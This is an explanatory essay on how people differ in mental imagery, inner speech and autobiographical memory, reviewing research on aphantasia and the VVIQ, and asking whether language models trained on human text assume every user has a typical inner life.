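# Do language models assume that every user has a typical inner life?

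## How do people differ in imagery, memory and thought?

Inner experience is what a person is aware of in their own mind, such as images, silent speech, memories and feelings. It varies a good deal between people, and advice that helps one person can be useless to another. Suppose an anxious user asks a chatbot how to calm down, and it tells them to close their eyes and picture a calm beach. This user has aphantasia, which means having no voluntary visual mental images, or almost none. They know what a beach is, but when they close their eyes they don't see the picture that the exercise depends on.

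One such reply is weak evidence, because most people can picture the beach, the user had not mentioned aphantasia, and a friend might well have offered the same advice. The question is whether language models regularly describe minds and give advice as if everyone had the majority's inner experience. A model's default assumption, in this sense, is whatever its answers presuppose about a user who has said nothing on the matter. Anyone can look for such assumptions in the text, and a model need not hold beliefs to make them.

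A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model, from an enormous body of mostly human writing. Preference training then adjusts the model towards answers that human or automated raters prefer. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation begins. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person would, such as a 40-year-old nurse who has no mental images.

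Whether a default assumption is wrong, and for how many people, depends on how people actually differ.

### Visual imagery

In 1880 the British scientist Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and rate how bright, well defined and colourful the image was. Some of them, often scientists, protested that mental imagery was unknown to them. His cousin Charles Darwin pictured some of the objects as distinctly as if he were looking at photographs. Zeman recounts in *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia* (2024) that psychologists paid little attention to the lifelong absence of imagery for about a century afterwards. He and his colleagues coined the word "aphantasia" for it in 2015.

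Most figures on how common aphantasia is are based on the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire (VVIQ), which the psychologist David Marks published in 1973. Respondents picture four scenes, including a relative or friend and a familiar shop, and rate how vividly they see four details of each. The details for the friend include the contour of the face and body and the colours of some familiar clothes. Ratings run from 1 (no image at all) through 2 (vague and dim) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision), so the sixteen ratings total between 16 and 80.

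The estimate with the largest sample comes from Wright, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities*. They gave the VVIQ to 3,049 people of 85 nationalities and added open data from two earlier studies, for a total of 9,063 people. Their own advertisements described a project on "cognitive processes" without mentioning imagery, so as not to attract or put off people who already knew that theirs was unusual. They sorted everyone into four groups, including hypophantasia (only dim or vague mental images) and hyperphantasia (images nearly as vivid as sight).

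| Group | VVIQ total | People | Share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphantasia | 16 | 86 | 0.9% (0.8 to 1.2) |
| Hypophantasia | 17 to 32 | 299 | 3.3% (3.0 to 3.7) |
| Typical imagery | 33 to 74 | 8,129 | 89.7% (89.1 to 90.3) |
| Hyperphantasia | 75 to 80 | 549 | 6.1% (5.6 to 6.6) |

The lines between the groups are conventions. A person scores 16 only by answering 1, for no image, to all sixteen questions. Changing one of those answers to 2, "vague and dim", raises the score to 17, which counts as hypophantasia. The top score in that band is 32, which a person can reach by answering 2 throughout or by reporting twelve blanks and four images as vivid as sight. The "typical" band includes both people whose images are nearly all dim and people who see almost everything clearly.

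Reports that up to 4% of people have aphantasia mostly use a looser cut-off. In a study of 1,004 people in Britain and the United States, 3.9% scored 32 or less on the VVIQ, but only 0.8% scored 16, the lowest possible score. The cut-off of 32 gives 4.2% in the pooled data. Other researchers have used a cut-off of 23, which gave 2.6% in one sample and 1.5% in another. The form of the question matters even more than the cut-off. Among 5,010 Americans, 8.9% appeared to have aphantasia when they answered a single general question about their imagery, compared with 1.5% on the VVIQ with a cut-off of 23. "About 1%" and "about 4%" are therefore both defensible, as counts of different groups. The larger figure is probably more relevant to the beach exercise, since people who can picture only a vague, dim beach may not get much help from it either.

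A VVIQ score cannot be interpreted without knowing the direction of the scale and the version of the questionnaire. Marks's original scoring gave low numbers to vivid images, but many researchers have since reversed it. A total of 80 therefore means imagery as vivid as sight on the modern scoring and no imagery on the original. Subtracting a total from 96 converts it from one scoring to the other. Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, excluded 17 volunteers from their aphantasia group for unclear answers, such as scores at the very top of the scale that would have made sense under the older scoring. Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, describe a 32-item version, the VVIQ-2, which goes through the items once with eyes open and once with eyes closed, so its totals run from 32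 to 160.

The pooled sample was large but not representative of people in general. In the part that Wright and colleagues collected themselves, 2,197 of the 3,049 participants were women, and most participants were studying for, or already had, an undergraduate degree. Wright and colleagues found no significant difference by gender, education or continent, but they had too few people from Africa and South America to include those continents in the comparison. All the findings rely on people's own ratings, whose accuracy is disputed.

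Imagery also differs in ways other than vividness. Monzel, Digard and Zeman list several, including how easily a person can summon an image, whether they can hold or rotate it, and how often they use imagery. A VVIQ total does not show whether someone with sharp images seldom relies on them when planning an errand, or whether someone gets only a flash of an image that they cannot keep.

### Other senses, space and dreams

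People can also imagine sounds, tastes, smells, touch and movement, and those who lack visual imagery often have weaker imagery in these other senses too. Dawes and colleagues compared 267 people with aphantasia, recruited through online communities, with 203 people who had ordinary imagery. The aphantasia group gave lower ratings in every sense on average, but only 26% of them reported no imagery of any kind. In a separate survey of 2,000 people with aphantasia, which Zeman describes, 54% said that every sense was affected. The gap between the two percentages is smaller than it looks, because the survey counted faint as well as absent imagery, while the 26% had chosen the lowest possible rating on every question.

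A user who cannot picture a beach may still be able to imagine the sound of the surf or the warmth of the sand, while another user with the same VVIQ score may be able to imagine neither.

People with aphantasia still tend to have spatial imagery, the sense of where things lie in relation to each other. They score far below others on statements about colourful, bright images, but about the same on statements about spatial abilities, such as sketching the floor plan of a familiar building. Other people have object imagery but lack spatial imagery. One study of the general public, cited in Zeman's review, found a lack of object imagery in 3.1% of people and a lack of spatial imagery in 3.5%. Of the first 21 people whom Zeman's group described as having lifelong aphantasia, 17 dreamed in pictures, though they could not call up an image on purpose while awake.

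### Memory for one's own past

People with aphantasia do normally on most standard memory tests, or show at most a mild to moderate impairment. The difference is larger in autobiographical memory, the memory for events in one's own life. People with aphantasia describe past events and imagined future ones in less detail than people with ordinary imagery do.

Monzel, Nagai and Silvanto (2025), in *The role of subjective interoception in autobiographical deficits in aphantasia*, measured the link between imagery and memory in 468 people, of whom 69 had no imagery in any sense, 266 had weak imagery and 133 had stronger imagery. People with more vivid imagery tended to say they remembered events better (r = 0.55, so the two measures share about 30% of their variation). Average memory scores, out of a maximum of 5, were 1.85 for people without imagery, 1.97 for those with weak imagery and 2.92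 for the rest. The first two scores do not differ reliably, so weak imagery seems to bring hardly any advantage over none. The researchers recruited partly through a database of people with aphantasia, and because the sample included so many people with weak imagery, the correlation may be different in the general public.

People with severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) know the facts of their past but cannot relive them. They may know where they got married and who came, yet have no sense of being back in the room. They otherwise function normally in daily life. At least one of the three people in the first scientific report of SDAM also had aphantasia, and one researcher who wrote about his own case has proposed that SDAM is the most severe form of aphantasia. Zeman treats the two as overlapping, though their exact relation is still unsettled.

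Aphantasia and SDAM are not identical. *Invisible variations* (Digard, Jones and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,436 people who had volunteered because they considered their imagery either faint or vivid. Such a sample cannot show how common a trait is, but it can show which traits tend to occur together. Among respondents with the lowest possible VVIQ score, only 46% reported poor autobiographical memory, which is a much broader category than SDAM. Nobody has yet established how many people with aphantasia have SDAM.

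### Inner speech

Inner speech is silently talking to oneself. Fernyhough and Borghi explain in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool* (2023) that it takes several forms. It can be a dialogue or shrink to fragments, it can include other people's voices, and people may experience it as speaking or as listening.

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, tested whether having little inner speech affects what people can do. They started with 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about their habits of thought, such as talking problems through with themselves. They recruited 47 adults from the high end of the range for inner speech and 46 from the low end, and gave them four tasks.

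In the memory task, participants saw five written words one at a time, then typed them in order. With unrelated words, the high group placed an average of 4.19 correctly and the low group 3.69. The gap was similar for words that sound alike, such as "bought", "sort" and "taut" (3.43 against 3.02), and smaller for words that only look alike, such as "rough" and "through" (3.72 against 3.52). In the rhyme task, participants saw two pictures and judged whether the objects' names rhymed. When the names had similar spellings, as with "sock" and "clock", the high group was right 92% of the time and the low group 84%. For pairs like "drawer" and "door", the figures were 84% and 78%. The Scientific American article *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head* described the high group as faster at rhymes too, but the statistical analysis showed no reliable effect on speed.

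People with little inner speech did as well as others on the remaining tasks, which were switching between adding and subtracting and telling apart silhouettes of cats and dogs. Psychologists had expected self-talk to help with the switching. The gaps in memory and rhyming also disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud during the task. This suggests that speech can help whether it is silent or aloud. But participants chose whether to talk, only 23 did so in the memory task, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution about comparisons of this kind.

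They proposed the name anendophasia for having no inner speech, but it is disputed whether anyone has none. Their low group came from roughly the bottom fifth of scores on one questionnaire, and the psychologist Charles Fernyhough told Scientific American that this is "by no means an absence of inner speech". Cleveland Clinic, in its guidance for patients, also calls it unclear whether some people have no inner voice at all. There is therefore no figure for inner speech comparable to the 0.9% for aphantasia. The study supports the weaker claim that adults differ a lot in how much inner speech they have and that the difference has modest effects on some verbal tasks.

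Nedergaard and Lupyan also asked participants to guess how common various inner experiences are. Those with more inner speech gave higher estimates of how many people think in the form of a conversation with themselves, but not of how many see vivid images. The association was fairly weak, but people seem to take their own case as a guide to everyone else's, at least for the trait in question.

### Thought without words or images

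People who have neither mental images nor an inner voice say they can still think. Many people with aphantasia say that they "just know" things. Asked whether grass or a pine tree is a darker green, most people would probably consult a mental image. People with aphantasia also get such questions right, though in one study they took longer. It remains unclear whether they use images they are unaware of or only their knowledge of grass and pines.

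Psychologists use the term "unsymbolised thinking" for having a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. For example, a person might wonder whether they left the oven on, and be quite sure they are wondering this, with no sentence in their head and no picture of an oven.

The main evidence comes from experience sampling, in which people are asked at random moments what was in their mind just then. In one version, descriptive experience sampling, participants carry a beeper through an ordinary day. When it sounds, they note what they were aware of in the instant before, and an interviewer goes through the notes with them soon afterwards. People get better at this with practice. The method avoids a weakness of questionnaires, where respondents have to sum up their whole mental life and may answer according to the kind of mind they believe they have. Its drawback is that every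 sampled moment needs an interview.

Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, applied it to 30 American students and collected ten moments from each. Inner seeing (visual imagery) occurred in 34% of the moments, inner speech and feelings in 26% each, and unsymbolised thinking and sensory awareness in 22% each. Sensory awareness means attending to a sensation for its own sake, such as the cold of a glass. The figures add up to more than 100% because one moment can include several kinds of experience.

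Those are averages, and the students differed widely. Still, about two-thirds of the moments had no image and about three-quarters had no inner speech, which counts against the idea that a typical person is always thinking in words or pictures. Ten moments are also too few to establish that someone never has a particular experience. A person who has inner speech a tenth of the time has about a 35% chance of having none at ten random beeps (0.9^10).

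### How the traits combine

In synaesthesia, one experience triggers a second, unrelated one, so a person may see colours when hearing music or find that the letter K is green. In the survey by Digard and colleagues, between a quarter and a third of respondents with hyperphantasia reported synaesthesia, compared with 3.3% of those with the lowest VVIQ score. Self-reports of synaesthesia are not always confirmed by testing, however. When researchers used the standard objective test for coloured letters, they found this form of synaesthesia no less often among people with aphantasia than among others, although people with aphantasia tended to know that K is green, while others saw it as green.

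Digard and colleagues looked for traits that tend to occur together among 3,883 people whose VVIQ scores lay between 16 and 23. Their best statistical model divided these people into three groups. People in one group had weak or missing imagery in most or all senses but few other difficulties. People in another kept imagery in some senses and commonly had visual dreams. People in the third, which the researchers call "aphantasia +", often also had trouble with autobiographical memory, finding their way and recognising faces. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp, since the model could place only 63% of people in one of them with confidence. But many people with no visual imagery at all reported none of the extra difficulties. This finding, which does not depend on exactly where the boundaries lie, led Digard and colleagues to doubt that a lack of visual imagery directly causes those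 difficulties.

We can therefore infer fairly little about the rest of a person's mind from their aphantasia. Its effects on everyday life are usually subtle, and Monzel, Digard and Zeman do not regard it as a disorder, though it can affect therapy, study and eyewitness testimony.

These traits are also distinct from autism and ADHD, though all of them can be called "neurodivergent", a broad word for minds that differ from the statistical norm. Clinicians diagnose autism from social communication and from restricted or repetitive behaviour, and ADHD from inattention, hyperactivity and impulsiveness. Mental images and inner speech are not among the criteria for either. There does seem to be some statistical link between imagery and autism. In one study that Zeman reviews, people with aphantasia scored higher than a comparison group on a questionnaire about autistic traits, though none of them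 had an autism diagnosis. Writers on autism have also associated it with thinking in pictures, and Zeman expects that both extremes of imagery may occur in autistic people. There is less evidence on ADHD. Digard and colleagues added questions about both conditions to their survey only in July 2024, and under a tenth of their respondents answered them. An autistic user may have aphantasia, hyperphantasia or neither, so testing how a chatbot advises autistic users does not show what it would suggest to someone who cannot picture a beach.

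## How far can reports about one's own mind be trusted?

To judge whether a model has misdescribed someone's mind, we need some account of what that mind is like, and in practice we nearly always rely on what the person says about it. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have no mental images, and it replies that everyone has them and some people just don't notice. Many users would find that reply presumptuous, but it could be true. Some researchers hold a similar view, because people who report no imagery do surprisingly well on tasks that seem to need it.

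### The puzzle of aphantasia

Galton was astonished that the scientists who denied having mental images could still give lifelike descriptions of what they had seen. He wrote that some people without imagery even became painters of Royal Academy standard. The philosopher Ian Phillips, who considers himself to have aphantasia, calls this the puzzle of aphantasia in *Aphantasia reimagined* (2025).

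Phillips describes an experiment by Pounder and colleagues (2022), who compared people with aphantasia (VVIQ scores of 25 or less) with people scoring 35 or more. Participants watched boxes change colour one after another and then tapped them in the same order, which most people do by joining the boxes with imaginary lines. They also judged whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional shape from different angles. People usually say they do this by turning one of the shapes in their mind, and they take longer the further it has to turn. In a third task, participants worked out the smallest number of moves needed to rearrange three coloured balls. The two groups were about equally accurate on all three tasks. People with aphantasia were somewhat slower on the harder ball problems, and those with the lowest possible VVIQ score were slower at rotating shapes.

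Knight and colleagues (2022) tried to design a memory task that people could not do without mental images. They showed a patch of stripes for a quarter of a second, covered it with another pattern, and asked nine seconds later how the stripes had sloped. In half the trials, participants also had to memorise a sequence of dots during the wait. People with the lowest VVIQ score did as well as everyone else.

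People with aphantasia tend to give less detail about their past, but Phillips considers it an open question whether they remember less. In one study, they drew fewer of a scene's objects when sketching it from memory, but they also added fewer objects that were never there. They may have remembered as much as others but been more reluctant to draw things they were unsure of.

### Four explanations

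One explanation is that people with aphantasia have the same experiences as everyone else but describe them differently. Nobody can directly compare their mental images with another person's, so what one person calls "vague and dim" another may call "no image at all". Phillips replies that he has reasonably vivid imagery for sounds and nothing like it for sights, and that it would be strange if he understood the question about one but not the other. This is a good reply for people like him, but it helps less with people who report no imagery for any of the senses, because they have no imagery of their own to compare with. They made up about a quarter of the aphantasia group in the survey by Dawes and colleagues.

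Many people with aphantasia report dreaming in pictures, hearing sounds in the mind's ear and feeling ordinary emotions. These reports count against another possibility, that people with aphantasia have mental images but fail to notice them, because a general weakness at observing one's own mind should affect more than one kind of experience.

A third group of researchers think that the images exist but are unconscious. Whether this makes sense depends on the definition of imagery. Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, discusses the philosopher Bence Nanay's definition of imagery as any perceptual representation that the senses did not directly trigger. This definition doesn't require the person to experience the imagery. Michel, Morales and colleagues, in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* (2025), compare aphantasia to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual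 cortex respond to things that they say they cannot see. Michel and colleagues consider the unconscious imagery view clearly superior to its rivals, but Blomkvist concludes that we still don't know whether it is correct.

Brain scans give some support to the idea of unconscious imagery. The review *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) describes an experiment by Chang and colleagues, who could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex what people were trying to imagine, whether or not they had aphantasia. But in people with aphantasia, these patterns did not match those from seeing the same things. Using the patterns from one to decode the other was 43.9% accurate for people with ordinary imagery and 26.2% accurate for people with aphantasia, which was not reliably better than chance. The visual cortex of people with aphantasia may therefore not have been forming an ordinary picture that they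 failed to notice.

Chang's team could decode deliberate attempts at imagery, but another team could not. Scientific American's *Many people don’t see mental images* (2026) reports that Giulia Cabbai and her colleagues played sounds such as barking to people with and without aphantasia in a scanner. The visual cortex carried information about the source of the sound in both groups, although people with aphantasia reported seeing nothing. But when the researchers asked participants to visualise the source, they could no longer decode it in the aphantasia group.

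The remaining explanation is that the reports are accurate, and people with aphantasia have no imagery and solve the tasks by other means. Someone might remember the slope of a stripe as "two o'clock", for example. There is good evidence that some people do this. Most people remember horizontal and vertical stripes better than slanting ones. In one experiment, people with aphantasia did not show this difference, though they did as well overall as other people. A man known as MX, who lost his imagery in adulthood, did worse on a spatial task when he had to keep saying "the" aloud, but not when he had to tap out a pattern. Most people show the reverse, so MX was probably using words.

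Verbal descriptions are unlikely to explain all of the results, because Knight and colleagues left very little time to put a slope into words. Weber and colleagues (2024) used a similar task in a scanner and could decode the stripes from activity in early visual areas equally well in both groups. The better they could decode a person's stripes, the better that person tended to remember them. Phillips concludes that at least some people with aphantasia are using something like imagery.

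### Physiological tests

If people with aphantasia have ordinary imagery but describe it oddly, or have it unconsciously, that imagery should affect their bodies and perception as it does in other people. Researchers have looked for three such effects.

The best-known test uses binocular rivalry. When one eye is shown green horizontal stripes and the other red vertical ones, the person sees first one pattern and then the other. Joel Pearson and his colleagues found that people who imagine one of the patterns beforehand are more likely to see that one first. Keogh and Pearson (2018) found no such effect in people with aphantasia. Participants still report which pattern they saw, but they do not have to judge how vivid their imagery was.

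The rivalry test is less clear-cut for individuals. McKilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, note that a surprising number of people who report no imagery do show priming. Monzel, Digard and Zeman explain that more vivid imagery goes with stronger priming only when the comparison includes people with no imagery. The relationship disappears among people with typical imagery, so the test may show whether someone forms an image at all but show little about how vivid it is.

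Wicken and colleagues (2021) measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat, while participants read frightening stories and while they looked at frightening pictures. The stories produced a clear rise in people with imagery and almost none in people with aphantasia. The pictures affected both groups, so people with aphantasia could be frightened, but reading was not enough to frighten them. The researchers also had participants summarise the stories to check that they had read and understood them. Monzel's group later found the same difference with material meant to arouse sympathy.

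The third test measures people's pupils, which shrink a little when they imagine something bright and widen when they imagine something dark. Kay, Keogh and colleagues (2022), in *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, showed people bright or dark triangles for five seconds, waited for the after-image to fade, and asked them to imagine the same triangles. The 42 people with ordinary imagery had wider pupils when imagining dark triangles than bright ones, and those with a larger difference tended to show stronger rivalry priming (r = 0.62 for trials with a single triangle).

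The 18 people with aphantasia showed no such difference on average, though their pupils reacted normally to real triangles. Their pupils also widened more when they tried to imagine four triangles than just one. Pupils widen with mental effort, so they seem to have been trying. This bears on Michel and colleagues' suggestion that people with aphantasia may not engage their imagery in such experiments.

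Kay and colleagues admitted people to the aphantasia group only if they had both a low VVIQ score and weak rivalry priming, so the pupil result does not independently confirm their questionnaire answers. The evidence that the group had no pupil effect was also modest, because the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

Later studies make the pupil test look much weaker as a way of classifying people. *Pupil Size Reflects Trial‐Level Variability in Imagery Vividness During Immersive Storytelling* (Vanbuckhave, Eikner and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in Norway and the Netherlands with 115 people who were not selected for unusual imagery. Participants read or listened to stories set in bright or dark places, and some also imagined scenes of their own choosing. If imagined light had no effect, about half the participants would still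 have had wider pupils for the dark scenes by chance.

| Study and task | People | Wider pupils for dark than for bright |
|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues: one triangle, ordinary imagery | 42 | 38 (90%) |
| Kay and colleagues: one triangle, aphantasia | 18 | 7 (39%) |
| Vanbuckhave and colleagues: reading stories | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Vanbuckhave and colleagues: hearing short stories | 34 | 21 (62%) |
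| Vanbuckhave and colleagues: hearing a longer story | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Vanbuckhave and colleagues: imagining a scene freely | 28 | 17 (61%) |

Kay's participants had just seen the triangles and knew exactly how bright they were, whereas readers of a story have to picture it for themselves, and the eye movements involved in reading can also affect the pupils. Vanbuckhave and colleagues found a larger effect for stories that people said they had imagined vividly, but it had no convincing relationship with VVIQ scores. The pupil therefore seems to reflect how vivid an image is at the time better than how vivid a person's imagery generally is. Gardner, Saurels and Arnold (2026), in *Imagery modulates the pupillary response*, also found that imagining dark scenes widened people's pupils, but that the size of the effect did not correlate with their vividness ratings.

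Even the original results would not justify diagnosing anyone with aphantasia from their pupil responses. If 4% of people have aphantasia, as the looser VVIQ cut-off implies, and the rates in Kay's experiment hold for everyone, only about one in five people who lacked the expected pupil difference would have aphantasia. The rest would have ordinary imagery, because people with ordinary imagery far outnumber those with aphantasia.

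The physiological tests are fairly good evidence that people who say they have no mental images do, as a group, lack something. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that these people have ordinary imagery without knowing it. But no test yet allows a researcher, let alone a chatbot, to overrule a particular person's account.

### Imagery that the questionnaires miss

People with aphantasia tend to keep their spatial imagery, and Phillips thinks they use it to do the tasks. He thinks most of them lack object imagery, which includes colour and brightness. He uses "spatial imagery" broadly, for any schematic sense of shape, position or movement, including how something would feel in the hand.

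This would account for both sets of results. To compare two shapes, a person can imagine grasping one and turning it, and even people blind from birth can do mental rotation. To remember the slope of some stripes, a person can imagine tilting a hand. Neither task requires imagining colour or brightness. But without imagined brightness, the pupils have nothing to react to, and without imagined red or green, nothing influences the rivalry test. Imagining only where the monster is standing probably isn't enough to make someone sweat.

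On this account, people with aphantasia are reporting accurately, and the problem is the question. The VVIQ's questions are about sunrises, rainbows and the colours of clothes, so someone with only schematic imagery would naturally answer "no image at all". Dean and Morris (2003) found that VVIQ scores did not correlate with how well people rotated shapes. But when participants were asked how easily they could imagine the particular shape in front of them, or its rotation, several of the answers did correlate with performance.

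The breadth of "spatial imagery" is also a weakness, because a category that includes touch and movement can be made to fit many results. Phillips accepts that researchers still have to establish which kinds of imagery people keep. He also needs another explanation for some results, because people can't use spatial imagery to judge which of two things is darker, as in the question about grass and pine trees. For a similar French test with foods, Phillips suggests that people with aphantasia relied on what they knew about bananas and courgettes.

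In a September 2026 talk, *Imagery without Pictures*, the philosopher Lu Teng argued that much of ordinary people's visual imagery is "schematic" and does not resemble a faded version of seeing. She connects it with the way we perceive a cat partly behind a curtain as a whole cat, and uses the same idea to explain how people with aphantasia manage imagery tasks. In *Vividness of mental imagery*, Schwarzkopf, Yu and colleagues found that many survey respondents reported having mental depictions without "seeing" them, which also fits poorly with the usual idea of a picture in the head. If Teng is right, a model that describes imagination as looking at an inner photograph misdescribes many people with ordinary imagery too.

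### Can the VVIQ identify aphantasia?

Marks himself objects to using the VVIQ as a diagnostic test. In *Defining and ‘diagnosing’ aphantasia*, Blomkvist and Marks (2023) complain that researchers define aphantasia as having no voluntary images, then study groups that include people who have some. Studies also use different cut-offs, which makes their results hard to compare, and mixed groups could hide whatever causes a complete absence of imagery. Pounder and colleagues, for example, found slower shape rotation only among the lowest scorers, a difference that a mixed group can conceal.

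Blomkvist and Marks are also concerned about people diagnosing themselves online. The Aphantasia Network's website offers a version of the questionnaire that the organisation changed in several ways without validating the result. Some visitors may believe that a scientific test has shown they have aphantasia, and may worry about it. Blomkvist and Marks would rather call aphantasia an individual difference than a condition, and they want a new measure designed specifically for it.

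People with the lowest possible VVIQ score, 16, may still have some imagery. When Zeman's group asked people with this score whether they ever had brief flashes of imagery, 30% said yes and nearly 10% were unsure. At the other end of the scale, two people with equally good imagery may rate it differently because one believes it could be better. Monzel, Digard and Zeman consider this the biggest limitation of such questionnaires, except for people with no imagery at all, who can notice that they have none without knowing how vivid other people's images are.

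Monzel, Pickering and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining the vividness of visual imagery questionnaire as a single item screener*, defend the VVIQ with data from 35,467 people in 159 countries. They accept that other aspects of imagery need other measures, but argue that the VVIQ is sufficient for identifying aphantasia. They found its sixteen questions largely redundant for that purpose. People can be screened with a single question, in which they picture a place they know very well, in every possible detail, and say how vivid the picture is. This question rarely mislabels people who do not have aphantasia, though it misses some who do.

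This is good evidence that people answer consistently, but weaker evidence that their answers are true, because the researchers judged the single question by its agreement with the VVIQ, which is also a self-report. The data came from the Aphantasia Network's website, which probably attracts people with unusual imagery, and the network's founder is one of the researchers. Still, the two sides agree that researchers should separate people with no imagery from people with faint imagery. This distinction also matters when a user tells a chatbot "I have aphantasia", since they could mean either.

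### Does anyone lack inner speech altogether?

There is more doubt about anendophasia. The commentary *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* accepts Nedergaard and Lupyan's results on word memory and rhyming as an original contribution. It rejects their conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all, because it finds no compelling evidence for this in the experiments or in the earlier data and anecdotes they cite.

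The objection seems right as far as the experiments go, and it is close to Fernyhough's. But it does not show that everybody has an inner voice. A person who says they have never had one could be correct, and researchers would need other evidence to find out, such as samples of that person's experience from many occasions.

### What can a model responsibly say?

A model can give sensible advice without deciding which of these explanations is correct. If a user says they see nothing when they try to picture a beach, then under every explanation above except odd wording and faulty introspection, they have no conscious picture of it. Those two explanations fit the evidence poorly. The model can therefore treat the report as the best available description of the user's experience and suggest something that doesn't depend on seeing a beach.

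A model should be more careful about predicting what will fail. Blomkvist and Marks cite a study in which people with aphantasia benefited as much as others from instructions to use imagery as a memory aid. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* reports an experiment on weakening a learned fear by repeatedly imagining its trigger, and finds that thinking about the trigger without picturing it can be enough. Users without mental images may therefore benefit from a visualisation exercise by doing it in their own way, and they can judge better than the model whether it helped.

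The evidence does not support a confident account of why some people report having no mental images. A model that told such a user "your brain doesn't produce images" would go beyond what researchers know, and so would one that told them they have images they are unaware of. Similarly, if a user says they have no inner voice, a model can suggest writing a problem down or talking it through aloud without diagnosing anendophasia or insisting that everyone has an inner voice.

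## Why might a model trained on text assume a typical mind?

A language model learns about minds almost entirely from what people have written. If most writers assume everyone's inner experience is like their own, a model that predicts their writing well will pick up the same assumption. Training can also make the assumption more common in the model's answers than it was in the original text.

### People who generalise from their own minds

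When Galton asked scientists about their mental images, most of the first ones he approached thought he was being fanciful. *Statistics of Mental Imagery* quotes one who objected that the questions assumed a "mind's eye". He wrote that he could call his memory of a scene a mental image "only by a figure of speech", and that he did not see it any more than someone who can recite a thousand lines of Sophocles sees the lines.

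He must have often come across talk of the mind's eye, and had evidently taken it for a metaphor. Galton had made the opposite mistake and believed that everybody understood "mental imagery" as he did. Outside scientific circles, he met many people who said their images were distinct and full of colour. When he pretended not to believe them, they were surprised that anyone could doubt it. Whether or not people had imagery, they had assumed that everyone else was the same.

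Such misunderstandings can last because people with and without mental imagery use the same words. Galton remarked that visualising has influenced the vocabulary of every language. Someone without imagery may write "I can picture it now" as a figure of speech, and a model trained on that sentence gets another example of a person who apparently sees a picture. Galton also knew men without imagery who never returned his questionnaire, and others whose images were too faint for them to describe. People without imagery have little reason to write about it, so written accounts probably over-represent people who have it. This may have changed somewhat since 2015, when the word "aphantasia" gave people without imagery a subject to write about.

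Galton then made a hasty generalisation of his own when he declared that there was "no doubt whatever" that scientists as a class have feeble imagery. But he also ranked 100 men by the vividness of their mental images. At least half of them were distinguished in science or other intellectual work, and only a handful reported no image at all. The man in fiftieth place, a physiologist, called his image fairly clear and at least half as bright as the real scene. Psychology textbooks nevertheless repeated Galton's conclusion for more than a century, so a model trained on them would learn it too.

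### The visualiser's fallacy

Asked whether a cat's ears are pointed or floppy, most people would probably picture a cat's head and look at the ears. Scholz (2024), in *The Visualizer's Fallacy*, argues that this experience leads people astray when they hear about aphantasia. Their reasoning can be written out as follows:

1. When I do this task, I see a mental image.
2. Nobody can do the task without a mental image.
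3. People with aphantasia do the task.
4. People with aphantasia must therefore have mental images, whatever they say.

People who form a mental image while doing a task can't conclude from their own experience that the task requires one. The image may be only one way to do the task, or it may not help at all. If the task did require an image, it would follow that people with aphantasia who do it must use one too.

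Scholz thinks researchers make a subtler version of the mistake when they suggest that people with aphantasia use unconscious images. These researchers accept that the conscious experience is unnecessary, but they still assume that everyone needs the brain activity that normally goes with it.

The same false premise, that a task requires mental images, can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Someone who accepts it and believes that a user has no mental images will infer that the user can't do the task. A chatbot would make this error if it told a user with aphantasia to expect trouble with rotating shapes. In one experiment that Scholz cites, people with aphantasia were slower at rotating shapes but gave more correct answers than other people did.

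Scholz gives examples of how people with aphantasia manage without mental images. One person, when asked to count the windows in their house, said they "sort of fly through the house" and check each room for the idea of a window. Others labelled their drawings to help them remember where things had been.

These examples do not show that people can do the tasks without any imagery. Flying through a house sounds a lot like the spatial imagery that Phillips thinks most people with aphantasia keep. If he is right, the tasks may well require spatial imagery. This objection doesn't undermine Scholz's diagnosis, because people who see a picture while counting windows cannot tell from that which kind of imagery they are relying on. But it limits what a model can tell users, because there is good evidence that they don't need to see a picture and much less evidence that they need no imagery at all.

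It is also unclear how many people reason the way Scholz describes. Scholz cites the psychologist Bill Faw, who has aphantasia and met with disbelief from psychologists and philosophers at conferences. Gary Lupyan, one of the researchers who proposed the term anendophasia, told Scientific American that people are surprised by differences in inner speech because "they'd assumed everyone is like them". The guesses about inner speech in Lupyan's study with Nedergaard give this some support.

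In a survey that Phillips mentions, however, students greatly overestimated how much people's mental imagery differs. They guessed that about a third of people have aphantasia and about half have hyperphantasia, which would leave only about a sixth in between. In the pooled VVIQ data, nearly 90% of people fell into the typical band.

People may estimate in a survey that many others lack some inner experience, but write as if every reader has it. Someone who believes that a third of people have no mental images may still begin a relaxation script with "picture a calm beach", because they aren't thinking about those people as they write. A model learns from both surveys and scripts, and its training text probably contains many more scripts.

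### What people write about inner speech

Scholars have also described inner speech as more universal than it seems. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) quotes the psychologist Bernard Baars, who wrote that human beings "talk to themselves every moment of the waking day". Another scholar called inner dialogue universal and continuous. In the beeper studies by Hurlburt and his colleagues, inner speech occurred in about 23% of sampled moments on average, and individual participants ranged from almost none to almost all.

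Hurlburt and colleagues suspect that many of these scholars looked into their own minds and generalised. Looking may distort the result, because asking oneself "what am I thinking?" is talking to oneself. In Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, Hurlburt compares this to a refrigerator light, which is on whenever anyone opens the door to check.

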